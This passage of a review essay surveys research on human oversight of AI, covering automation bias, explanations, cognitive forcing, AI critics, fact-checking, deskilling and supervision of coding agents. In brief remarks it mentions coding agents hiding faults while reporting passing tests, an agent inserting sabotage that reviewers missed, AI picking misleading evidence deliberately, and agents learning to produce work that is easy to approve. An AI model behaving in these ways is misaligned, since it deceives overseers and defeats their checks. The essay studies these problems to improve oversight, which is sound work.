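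This is discouraging for scalable oversight, whose methods are meant for AI that outperforms its judges. But the results varied widely between experiments, most of which predate today's language models. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the work to people and others to the AI in advance. Their average result was positive (+0.22), but three experiments are too few to rule out chance.

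Explanations and confidence scores, which HCI researchers had studied much more often, made no significant difference on average.

### Explanations that persuade, and explanations that make checking cheap

Researchers hoped that explanations would help people catch an AI's mistakes, because people would reject an answer if the reasons for it made no sense. Several early experiments seemed to confirm this, because people who saw explanations scored higher than people who worked alone. Bansal and colleagues noticed that in all these experiments the AI alone was more accurate than both people working alone and people working with the AI. In one study of fake reviews, people scored 51% alone, the AI scored 87%, and the two together scored 75%. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would therefore have raised their score, whether or not it improved their judgement.

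Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which on the review tasks highlighted the words that supported the answer.

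On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People scored 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the most influential words were also highlighted. On all three tasks, people with the AI's help outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but explanations did not add to the gain. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. The book reviews were a partial exception, in that people did five points better with the highlighted words when the AI was wrong, possibly because most of its mistakes there were obvious.

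The researchers also tried arguing for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not significantly improve.

Participants learned after each question whether they had been right, feedback that overseers can't get in scalable oversight. The experiment also can't show how explanations affect a judge when the AI is far better than the judge. But unlike the earlier experiments, it distinguishes better judgement from obedience to the AI.

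Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute these disappointing results to the effort of checking. They argue that people weigh that effort against what they stand to gain, and that most explanations had not made checking easier. For example, following an AI's argument about a passage can take as much effort as reading the passage.

In one study, participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. It suggested which of four exits was correct, and it was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

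Highlighting the route made no difference to over-reliance on small and medium-sized mazes, which people could solve easily, but reduced it on the largest, a 50-by-50 grid. Writing out the same route as a list of directions ("left, left, up") worked no better than giving no explanation. In one version, the route turned blue where it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw it never accepted a wrong exit. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

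This is good evidence that the effort of checking matters. It is weaker evidence about explanations from language models, because the maze explanations always contained a visible mistake when the answer was wrong. An AI critic can sometimes provide something similarly easy to check. For example, if it says that the path "/safedir_private/keys" gets past the programmer's check, she can run the function with that path to find out. Three paragraphs on why the function is safe would give her more to assess.

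The effort of checking can't be the whole explanation either. The students in Linda Skitka's flight simulator could check an instruction by glancing at a gauge they knew to be reliable, and they still followed most of the false instructions. They were busy flying, though, so even a glance took some effort.

### Making people decide first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried to make people think before they accepted an AI's advice. They borrowed cognitive forcing functions from medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained the replacements it suggested.

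In one version, people had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In a third, they saw it only if they asked. The table compares these forcing designs with ordinary advice, which appeared immediately.

| Picked the right ingredient (%) | No AI | Ordinary advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42 | 56 | 57 |
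| Meals the AI got wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |

On meals where the AI was wrong, accuracy more than tripled when people were forced to think, but it was still much lower than that of people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The 19-point gain on those meals, which were a quarter of the total, should have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points, so people presumably lost most of that by rejecting good advice on the others. Under every design, they scored well below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the AI's choice of ingredient.

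The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. Deciding first doesn't guarantee independent judgment either. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment also recorded their own probabilities before reading GPT-4's answer, and research still made them more confident in its wrong answers.

The designs that reduced over-reliance were the ones people liked and trusted less. A company that chose the design its users preferred could therefore make its reviewers worse at catching errors. The forcing designs also helped people more if they enjoyed hard thinking.

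### Newer experiments with language models

Most of these experiments used classifiers or simulated advisers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, repeated the test with answers from ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search engine built on language models. They asked 308 people factual questions that few could answer from memory, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

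| Final answers that were right (%) | AI right | AI wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 21.8 | 44.5 |
| With explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 | 47.7 |
| With sources | 73.4 | 31.8 | 52.6 |
| With both | 79.9 | 23.1 | 51.5 |

As in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the sources' benefit when the AI was wrong. Anyone who always agreed with the AI would have scored 50%, and on average only people with sources did better.

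People opened a source only about a quarter of the time. Some of those who did found that it contradicted the AI, and 45 participants wrote that they had changed their answer for this reason. People also relied less on explanations that contradicted themselves. For example, one wrong answer claimed that Brazil has at least two thirds of its continent's population, but gave the two populations as 213 million and 430 million. The low scores in the table should not be taken as typical, because Kim and colleagues kept only questions on which people in a pilot study had done worse than guessing.

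In a more recent test of forcing designs, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI presented its plan along with a draft. Asking people to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to their mental load. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, although users thought it more helpful. This gives some support to having people review an agent's plan instead of its individual actions, provided that something makes them examine the plan. But spotting a faulty plan for a piece of writing is very different from spotting a dangerous command.

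### OpenAI's critic

Alignment researchers ran their own version of these experiments in 2024. McAleese and colleagues gave OpenAI's contractors a critic based on GPT-4 to help them review code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python. Contractors who had this help started with the critic's comments already in their review form, and could keep, edit or delete them, or add their own. They often kept the critic's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own.

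The critic alone caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did alone. Contractors who had its help wrote more complete reviews than those who didn't, but no more complete than the critic's own. They did remove some of the bugs it had invented and some of its trivial complaints. For a given level of completeness, the pair made fewer such complaints than the critic did at any of its settings. The contractors therefore complemented the critic, but only by filtering out false alarms. Similarly, in the flight simulator, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

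OpenAI also ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. This comparison probably overstates how much the critic helped reviewers judge answers, because the 24% covers only answers it had picked out and some contractors may have believed it too readily. Picking out the answers that most need a second look is still useful.

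The two sets of code used to compare critics and contractors contained only programs with known bugs, so they can't show how often a critic would lead a reviewer to reject sound code. The programs were also short. Models have improved greatly since then. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals. All three AI reviewers outscored the lowest-rated human reviewer on every measure and raised issues that no human had. But their criticisms overlapped far more than the human reviewers' did, so a second AI reviewer adds fewer new objections than a second person.

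### DeepMind's fact-checkers

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tried dividing the work in advance. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers Google's Gemini gave to real users was factually accurate. Specially trained fact-checkers supplied the reference verdicts.

Their AI checker breaks a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains whether they support each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence.

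The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online, who could search the web but had no help from the AI, were right 75.1% of the time. Taking a majority vote among several people improved on that figure but did not reach the AI's. (The paper gives the majority vote as 80.6% in its main text and 84.7% in an appendix.)

The AI was much weaker when its runs disagreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, and the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore used the people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest. The AI got about 1,513 of the other 1,638 sentences right, and the people got about 200 of the 280 right, so the total was

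(1,513 + 200) / 1,918 = 89.3%.

That is better than either could do alone, and the people involved had no assistance at all.

This works only if the AI's confidence shows where it is likely to be wrong, and if people do better than the AI on those sentences. The AI made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were on sentences where its confidence was above 62%. No person would see those sentences, so even perfect human judgement on the other 280 would raise overall accuracy only to 93.5%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which probably overstates the gain a little. But a range of thresholds gave better results than the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

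### Why evidence helped and verdicts did not

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences that were difficult for it. This was a tough test because the AI was less accurate on these sentences than the people it was assisting. They compared ten separate groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without help, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw a debate. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups.

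| What people saw | AI's verdict right (%) | AI's verdict wrong (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3 | 61.5 | 67.3 |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3 | 64.0 | 73.3 |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86 | about 45 | 69.8 |

The paper does not state the 45% in words, but it follows from the other figures.

Search results and quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. They raised accuracy when the AI's verdict was right and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. One likely reason is that an AI can find good evidence but draw the wrong conclusion from it, while someone who sees only the evidence may draw the right one. Software checked that each quotation matched the search results word for word, so the AI could not invent quotations. The AI could still pick misleading ones, and this method would protect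 people less well against an AI that did so on purpose.

Selecting the quotations also mattered, since people who saw only the raw search results did no better than people with no help, although they spent the longest on each sentence. Quotations also made people slower, so they didn't help by saving time. They probably helped by giving people something worth reading and leaving the decision to them.

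Seeing both the AI's reasoning and its verdict helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. The interface warned people that the AI could be mistaken. Some groups also saw the AI's confidence, which was never above 62% on these sentences. When the verdict was wrong, people who saw a verdict and the confidence still did significantly worse than unaided people. They apparently gave the verdict too much weight despite the low confidence.

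Jain and colleagues conclude that people over-rely on an AI when its verdict comes with reasoning or confidence, but the evidence that these additions make the difference is thin. A verdict alone did not significantly reduce accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong. However, at least one of the conditions without a significant reduction showed a drop almost as large as the one for a verdict with confidence, so it would be unsafe to conclude that verdicts are harmless on their own.

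The researchers offered some people double pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but this did not reduce over-reliance among those who saw reasoning and verdicts. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes, a larger bonus did reduce it. The difference may be that anyone who looks hard enough at a maze will see a line going through a wall, while careful reading does not always reveal the flaw in a plausible argument.

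### Debate, practice and the 91.3%

In the debate condition, people saw two complete outputs from the AI, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. They scored 64.9%, the lowest of the ten groups, though not significantly below people without help. They did not over-rely on the AI, but they also gained nothing when it was right. Jain and colleagues suspect that some people ignored the AI, which produced twice as much text as in any other condition.

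This result counts against one simple form of debate, in which the AI had not been trained to argue both sides and neither side could answer the other. Debate had worked best in experiments where the judge could not read the text under discussion, whereas these participants could search the web. The result still suggests that showing people opposing arguments is not enough, and that researchers should compare debate with a plain list of evidence.

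To get their best-known result, Jain and colleagues collected more verdicts from people who saw search results and quotations, and took a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 hard sentences. Combining it with the AI's verdicts on the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for the people without help.

The two-point gain should not be credited entirely to the evidence, because some people in this round had practised the task. Jain and colleagues had opened it to everyone who had taken part before, whereas the 89.3% came from the first round. In a later round, again with practised people, accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence. The fairest test is the comparison among the ten groups, which ran at the same time with different people in each. In that comparison, evidence raised individual accuracy on the hard sentences by six points.

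In the later round, people without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first. Practice may explain the rise, but the better fact-checkers may also have been more likely to come back. Evidence no longer made a significant difference. The fullest form of help, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now lowered accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

The most likely reason is that these people were more accurate on their own, so they lost more accuracy, on average, when they replaced their own verdict with the AI's. The AI was right on 60.5% of the hard sentences. Unaided people had been about seven points better than that in the ten-group experiment, and were now almost 14 points better. An assistant that does well in tests on new staff could therefore be making the same staff less accurate a few months later. To detect this, an organisation would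 have to keep some experienced people working without the assistant and compare them with those who use it.

### Reading an AI's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have proposed monitoring this text for signs of cheating and other bad behaviour. Showing it to human overseers might make them better at accepting right answers but worse at rejecting wrong ones. This happened in DeepMind's experiment when people read the reasoning along with the verdict, although that reasoning was a tidy summary written for readers.

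A few researchers have more directly tested how well people evaluate reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes an experiment in which people read chains of reasoning that contained errors. Those who agreed with the model's conclusion trusted it more and found fewer of the errors. Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice, a result that resembles the omission errors in the flight simulator.

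Long reasoning can also be hard to follow. Participants interviewed for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found it repetitive and overwhelming, and lost track when the model corrected itself. Some checked individual steps with a web search or against their own knowledge. Better displays might help, but there is little evidence so far. In *ReTrace* (2025), people judged answers correctly 17 times out of 18 from the raw text, and 16 or 17 times with two kinds of diagram. The questions were too easy to show a difference. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) sets a better standard by separately measuring whether people can follow the reasoning, find the faulty step and trust the answer to the right degree.

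Even a reader who found every faulty step could misjudge the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports on models trained to solve school mathematics problems with reasoning that software could check. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid reasoning, so a reader who rejected every answer with a faulty step would reject those correct answers too. The reader also couldn't be certain how the model had reached its answer, because it may have done useful work that it did not write down.

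These studies are about whether an answer or a step is correct. They don't test whether a person reading a coding agent's reasoning can tell that it is about to cheat or exceed its instructions, which monitoring would require. A useful experiment would compare people who see the agent's reasoning with people who see only direct evidence of what it did, such as test results and a list of changed files. A third group could record a decision based on the evidence before reading the reasoning, which would combine Buçinca and colleagues' forced first decision with the kind of help that worked best at DeepMind.

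## What happens to people who move from doing a task to supervising it?

People who supervise a machine understand less about the state of the work than people who do it themselves, and they take longer to step in when the machine fails. Human factors researchers have good experimental evidence for this, mostly from simulators. Supervisors may also lose the skill they need to judge the work. There are strong reasons to expect this, but little direct evidence yet from people who supervise AI agents.

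### Levels and stages of automation

People can hand over a task to varying degrees. In a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale. The table gives the scale roughly as later researchers quote it, with examples for a coding agent.

| Level | What the computer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The programmer works alone |
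| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a few of them, or one | The agent suggests fixes and she types one in |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The agent asks before running a command |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | The agent waits ten seconds, then runs the command |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The agent edits the files and lists its changes |
| 8–9 | Acts, and reports only if asked, or only if it decides to | The agent keeps a log that she can open |
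| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | She has no say |

An agent that asks permission for every command works at level 5. Anthropic's auto mode, which runs most actions without asking, is closer to level 7.

One number can't describe a whole job, however. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided tasks into four stages, and pointed out that a designer can automate each to a different level:

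1. Gathering information: the agent reads the files and error logs.
2. Analysing it: the agent works out what is causing the bug.
3. Choosing what to do: the agent picks a fix.
4. Doing it: the agent edits the files and runs the commands.

An agent that asks before each command has taken over the first three stages almost completely. The programmer controls only the fourth, and each request shows her little of the reading and reasoning behind it. A different agent could collect the relevant logs, leave the diagnosis and choice of fix to her, and then make the edits. Both agents need her consent to act, but she would know much more about what she was approving with the second.

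### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why the leftover work can be harder than the original job. She was writing about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument has seven steps:

1. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Her main tasks are then to watch the machine and to take over when it fails.
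2. Skills fade without use. A once experienced operator who has only been monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one".
3. She has to take over when something is already wrong, so she needs more skill than usual, not less.
4. People learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. The first supervisors of an automated plant learned this way when they ran it by hand, but their successors will not have done so.
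5. Good decisions also depend on knowing the current state of the process, which takes time to build up. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.
6. Nobody can watch attentively for rare faults for more than about half an hour, so an alarm has to do it. Somebody then has to notice when the alarm is broken.
7. The company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator. She therefore can't check those decisions one by one, and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

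Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training one.

The seventh step is the problem alignment researchers later called scalable oversight. Bainbridge said the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". Debate and AI critics are attempts to make the task possible by giving the person something smaller to check.

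Bainbridge's sixth step is too strong. Norman Mackworth's observers still reported about 73% of the signals after their first half hour, which is a serious decline but far from a complete failure. The fifth step matters less when the work can be paused. Bainbridge recommended shutting a process down automatically if that is simple and cheap, and thought the real difficulty was with processes that have to keep running, such as an aircraft in flight. A programmer can stop an agent that is editing a separate copy of the code and spend the afternoon reading, but she can't do that when the agent is repairing a live payment system. The points about skill and about checking a better decision-maker apply in both cases.

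Bainbridge also described how an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for a slow drift until it no longer can, so the operator sees nothing unusual until the process is beyond control. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". A coding agent can similarly hide a fault by working around a failing component and reporting that all the tests pass.

She found some of the usual remedies inadequate. Companies made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Simulators can teach general strategies, but they can't simulate faults that nobody has thought of. Her simplest suggestion was to let operators run the process by hand for a short period each shift.

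Almost thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* (2012) reviewed case studies from three domains and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Case studies can show that a problem persists, but not how common it is.

### Losing track of the work

Mica Endsley gave the knowledge in Bainbridge's fifth step its usual name, situation awareness. It consists of perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next.

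In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how relying on automation affects people when it fails. People made navigation decisions with different amounts of help from an expert system, an early kind of AI that recommended a choice. Some worked without it, and others let it decide everything. When the system failed and everyone had to decide alone, those who had relied on full automation took longer. They had perceived the basic facts about as well as the others but understood them less well. People who had kept some part in the decisions had smaller losses in understanding. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the cause was probably the change from working with information to passively receiving it.

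A supervisor can be alert and looking at the right screen and still not understand what she sees, because she has had no reason to work it out. This problem is different from the decline in attention during a watch, and a better display would not necessarily help her.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that, in studies of remote supervision, how well people take over depends heavily on how much time they have to do so, often more than on their experience.

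Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. As machines took over more of a task, people performed better and had less to do while the automation worked, but they performed worse when it failed and had lower situation awareness. The harm was most likely once the machine moved from analysing information (the second stage) to choosing what to do (the third).

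DeepMind's fact-checking experiment fits this pattern. Search results and selected quotations, which belong to the first two stages, made people more accurate. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made people much less accurate on the sentences where the verdict was wrong. The two bodies of work hardly overlap, so the agreement is encouraging. Eighteen experiments are not many, though, and most took place in laboratories with systems much simpler than a coding agent.

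An agent that stops at the diagnosis is slower and leaves more work to the programmer every day, but the benefit appears only when the agent is wrong. The best level of automation therefore depends on how often it fails and how bad the failures are.

### Losing the skill

Situation awareness can return within minutes, but a lost skill takes much longer to rebuild. The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during an examination. After its introduction, the doctors used the AI for some examinations and not others, depending on the date.

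In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, among patients examined without AI, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%).

The drop is large enough to matter to patients and unlikely to be due to chance, but the study can't show that the AI caused it. There was no comparison group of doctors who worked without AI over the same six months. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, and the centres did many more examinations in the second period, so haste or tiredness could also have contributed.

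Even if the AI was the cause, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. These doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so three months of occasional help seems unlikely to have erased much of their skill. They may have got used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen and searched less actively without it. A doctor could probably correct that habit faster than she could relearn a skill. Testing the same doctors after several weeks without the AI would help to distinguish a change in habit from a loss of skill.

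The study also looked at doctors who still did the examination themselves. A programmer who hands whole tasks to an agent gives up much more practice, so she might lose more skill. But she reads the agent's code, and reading good code is one way to learn. No long-term study has yet measured how well programmers find bugs unaided before and after a year of supervising agents.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

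Suppose a coding agent can work for 18 minutes before it needs the programmer, and then needs three minutes of her attention. She can use the 18 minutes to look after other agents. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed measures for this situation, and Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, turned them into an equation for the number of robots one person can run:

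number = unattended time / attention time + 1.

For the programmer, that is 18/3 + 1, or seven agents. Each agent needs three minutes of her time in every 21-minute cycle, so seven agents fill her time exactly.

*An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) lists the assumptions behind this figure: no two agents ever need the supervisor at once, she is never idle while one is waiting, and she always turns to the right one. These assumptions don't hold in practice, so the paper describes a version of the figure that adds waiting time to attention time. An agent may wait because the supervisor is busy with another, needs to reorient herself after switching, or hasn't noticed that it has stopped.

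If regaining context costs her three minutes each time, the number falls to

18 / (3 + 3) + 1 = 4.

If each agent also waits an average of three more minutes before she gets to it, she can supervise 18/9 + 1, or three, agents. Supervising them still takes all of her time, so if she wants half the day for her own work, she has to halve that number.

These figures do not approach a fixed human limit. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and Wood's users gained little from having more than about eight simulated robots in a search task, but that some other tasks have no such plateau.

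It is also hard to know how long a robot can work unattended, and operators often guess too high or too low. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator believes it can. In the paper's experiment, the two most common older models overestimated how many robots people could handle. The gap between actual and believed unattended time could be wide for a coding agent, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may keep working for hours without asking anything.

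The bigger problem is what counts as attention. Three minutes may be enough to answer an agent's question and send it on its way, but not to check what it has written. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, cite an estimate that coding agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. An agent that wrote at the slower rate for 18 minutes would produce 2,520 lines. At 40 lines a minute, the programmer would need 63 minutes to read them, and the formula gives

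18 / 63 + 1 ≈ 1.3.

This case is pessimistic because agents don't write code all the time, but it shows that the same programmer could keep seven agents busy while properly reviewing the work of only one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before any visible failure.

### What developers do in practice

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents at once. Eight said they usually ran three at a time. Participants lost track of which agent was doing what, and agents waited for answers to questions nobody had seen. One participant returned to a session and "couldn't remember or even find" the instructions given to it.

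The researchers then built a dashboard that shows what each agent is doing, which tasks depend on one another and which agents need a person. Sixteen developers had 20 minutes for one set of coding tasks with the dashboard and 20 minutes for another set without it.

| Average per developer | Without the dashboard | With the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |

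People with the dashboard also said that keeping track took less effort, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong. The study shows that a good display helps people run more agents, but not that they would catch more of the agents' mistakes, because no one had to review code or merge it into a project. There would probably be more mistakes to catch with more agents at work.

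For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 experienced developers how they oversee coding agents. The developers did much of the work before an agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, drafted plans with it and cut large tasks into small ones. They rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they found a mistake halfway through, some preferred to stop the agent and start again, because corrections seldom worked.

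Most of their checking came at the end, and they used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations or its summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, and some are sensible. Tests that a person has written or carefully reviewed can check far more than she could by reading. The last shortcut is the most worrying because it removes the check where the developer most needs one. One participant shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that they "looked legit".

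Several participants said that code they hadn't written was harder to check. One wanted to make a tiny change, something like a font size, and spent a long time figuring out how the agent's code worked. This is Bainbridge's fifth step in a new setting, because the participant still knew how to program but lacked the understanding of this program that comes from writing it.

Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and interviews only show what people say they do, which may differ from what they do. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks in mid-2025, which made it easier to skip watching and check the work at the end. There is much more to check when an agent has worked alone for a day.

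### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Overseeing an agent takes attention, an understanding of what it is doing, and skill in the task, and in their view supervising agents weakens all three. If developers then train agents on the approvals of overseers weakened in this way, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve.

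The evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others:

| Step | Main evidence | Does it come from agents? |
|---|---|---|
| People stop checking closely | Interviews with developers, tests of approvals | Yes |
| They lose track of what the system is doing | Endsley and Kiris, developers' accounts | Partly |
| They lose skill | The colonoscopy study, Bainbridge's argument | No |
| Training on their approvals makes agents harder to oversee | Research on chatbots that flatter users | No |

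Some of the support in the first row is less independent than it looks, because Passi also co-wrote the interview study. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands found a decline over a session, but most people approved the dangerous command even when it came early. Similarly, Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which more than 90% of developers failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. The researchers who ran it attributed 67% of the failures to minimal review of the code and only 11% to trust built up through routine use. Most of these people had hardly begun to oversee the work, so overseeing it had not worn them down.

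For the third row, Mitchell and colleagues also cite recordings of brain activity that showed weaker connections between regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. These people may only have been working less hard at the time, so the recordings don't show that they had lost an ability they would need later.

The colonoscopy study and Bainbridge's argument are about lost practice, so better data of the same kind would not show whether overseeing itself damages skill. A programmer who stops writing code may lose skill whether she spends the time supervising an agent, managing people or on holiday. To separate the effect of overseeing from that of lost practice, researchers would have to compare overseers with people who stopped doing the task for some other reason. Careful reviewing might turn out to slow the loss.

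Breaks help a tired overseer but do not restore skills lost through lack of practice. Restoring those skills requires regular work without the AI, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend, as Bainbridge did.

Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions and the user has to follow its plan as it unfolds. This difference shows that adapting will be harder, but not that people will fail to do it. The developers who now write instructions and tests in advance are already adapting, by moving their effort to a stage where they can still influence the result.

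One of the paper's proposals is to record how long reviewers take over each decision, which would help to show whether they are still reviewing. If they spend less and less time while their approval rate stays the same, or no more time on complicated changes than on simple ones, they may have stopped reviewing. They may also have become faster, or the agent may have improved, so the organisation would need to plant errors to find out which. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that timing reviewers is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse it to judge staff.

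### What the law requires, and what a stop button can't do

Lawmakers have taken up more of this research than most alignment researchers have. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside these rules.

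The Act, as passed in 2024, required most high-risk systems to comply by August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that deadline to no later than December 2027 for most of them and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

The article's awareness requirement is modest. When Skitka and colleagues taught people about automation bias, the participants followed fewer false instructions but missed just as many unannounced events. A company could therefore meet the requirement with a training course without solving the larger problem.

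Sarah Sterz and colleagues set out a more demanding standard in 2024, which Faas and colleagues cite. An overseer is effective only if they meet all four of its conditions: causal power to change the outcome, epistemic access to the knowledge needed to recognise a problem, self-control, and fitting intentions.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes an unusually strong form of causal power, in which a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This speed matters because an order that took an hour to carry out could take effect too late, even if the staff were alert. But it doesn't help staff notice a problem sooner. If they need three hours to realise that a model is doing something it shouldn't, the model will run for those three hours before anyone orders a halt.

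In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say that people need both the control to intervene and the understanding to recognise when they should. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it. Engineers can test a stop button in an afternoon, but finding out whether the person beside it would know when to press it takes an experiment with people.

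The fourth condition, motivation, is the easiest to overlook. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators, who apparently preferred running the plant to watching it, would otherwise switch the process to manual.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, saw something similar when they followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students, and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. They found this light load tolerable, but they disliked the repetition and could not see whether their feedback changed anything. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback first, so the team used it to update the assistant only once.

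Near the end, the researchers changed the interface. The tutors liked being able to filter which conversations they reviewed and share conversations with one another, but they still didn't know whether their work made any difference. The researchers concluded that somebody would have to act on the feedback and show the tutors the result, because no interface could fix that problem.

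## Which findings transfer to AI that learns from its overseers, and to AI overseers?

Findings about misplaced trust mostly transfer, and such trust can get worse when developers train an AI on its overseers' approval. Findings about tiredness and wandering attention explain less when even a fresh overseer could not have checked the work. AI overseers don't tire, but in experiments they have deferred to confident claims, left out dangers that weren't in their instructions, and made the same mistakes as other models.

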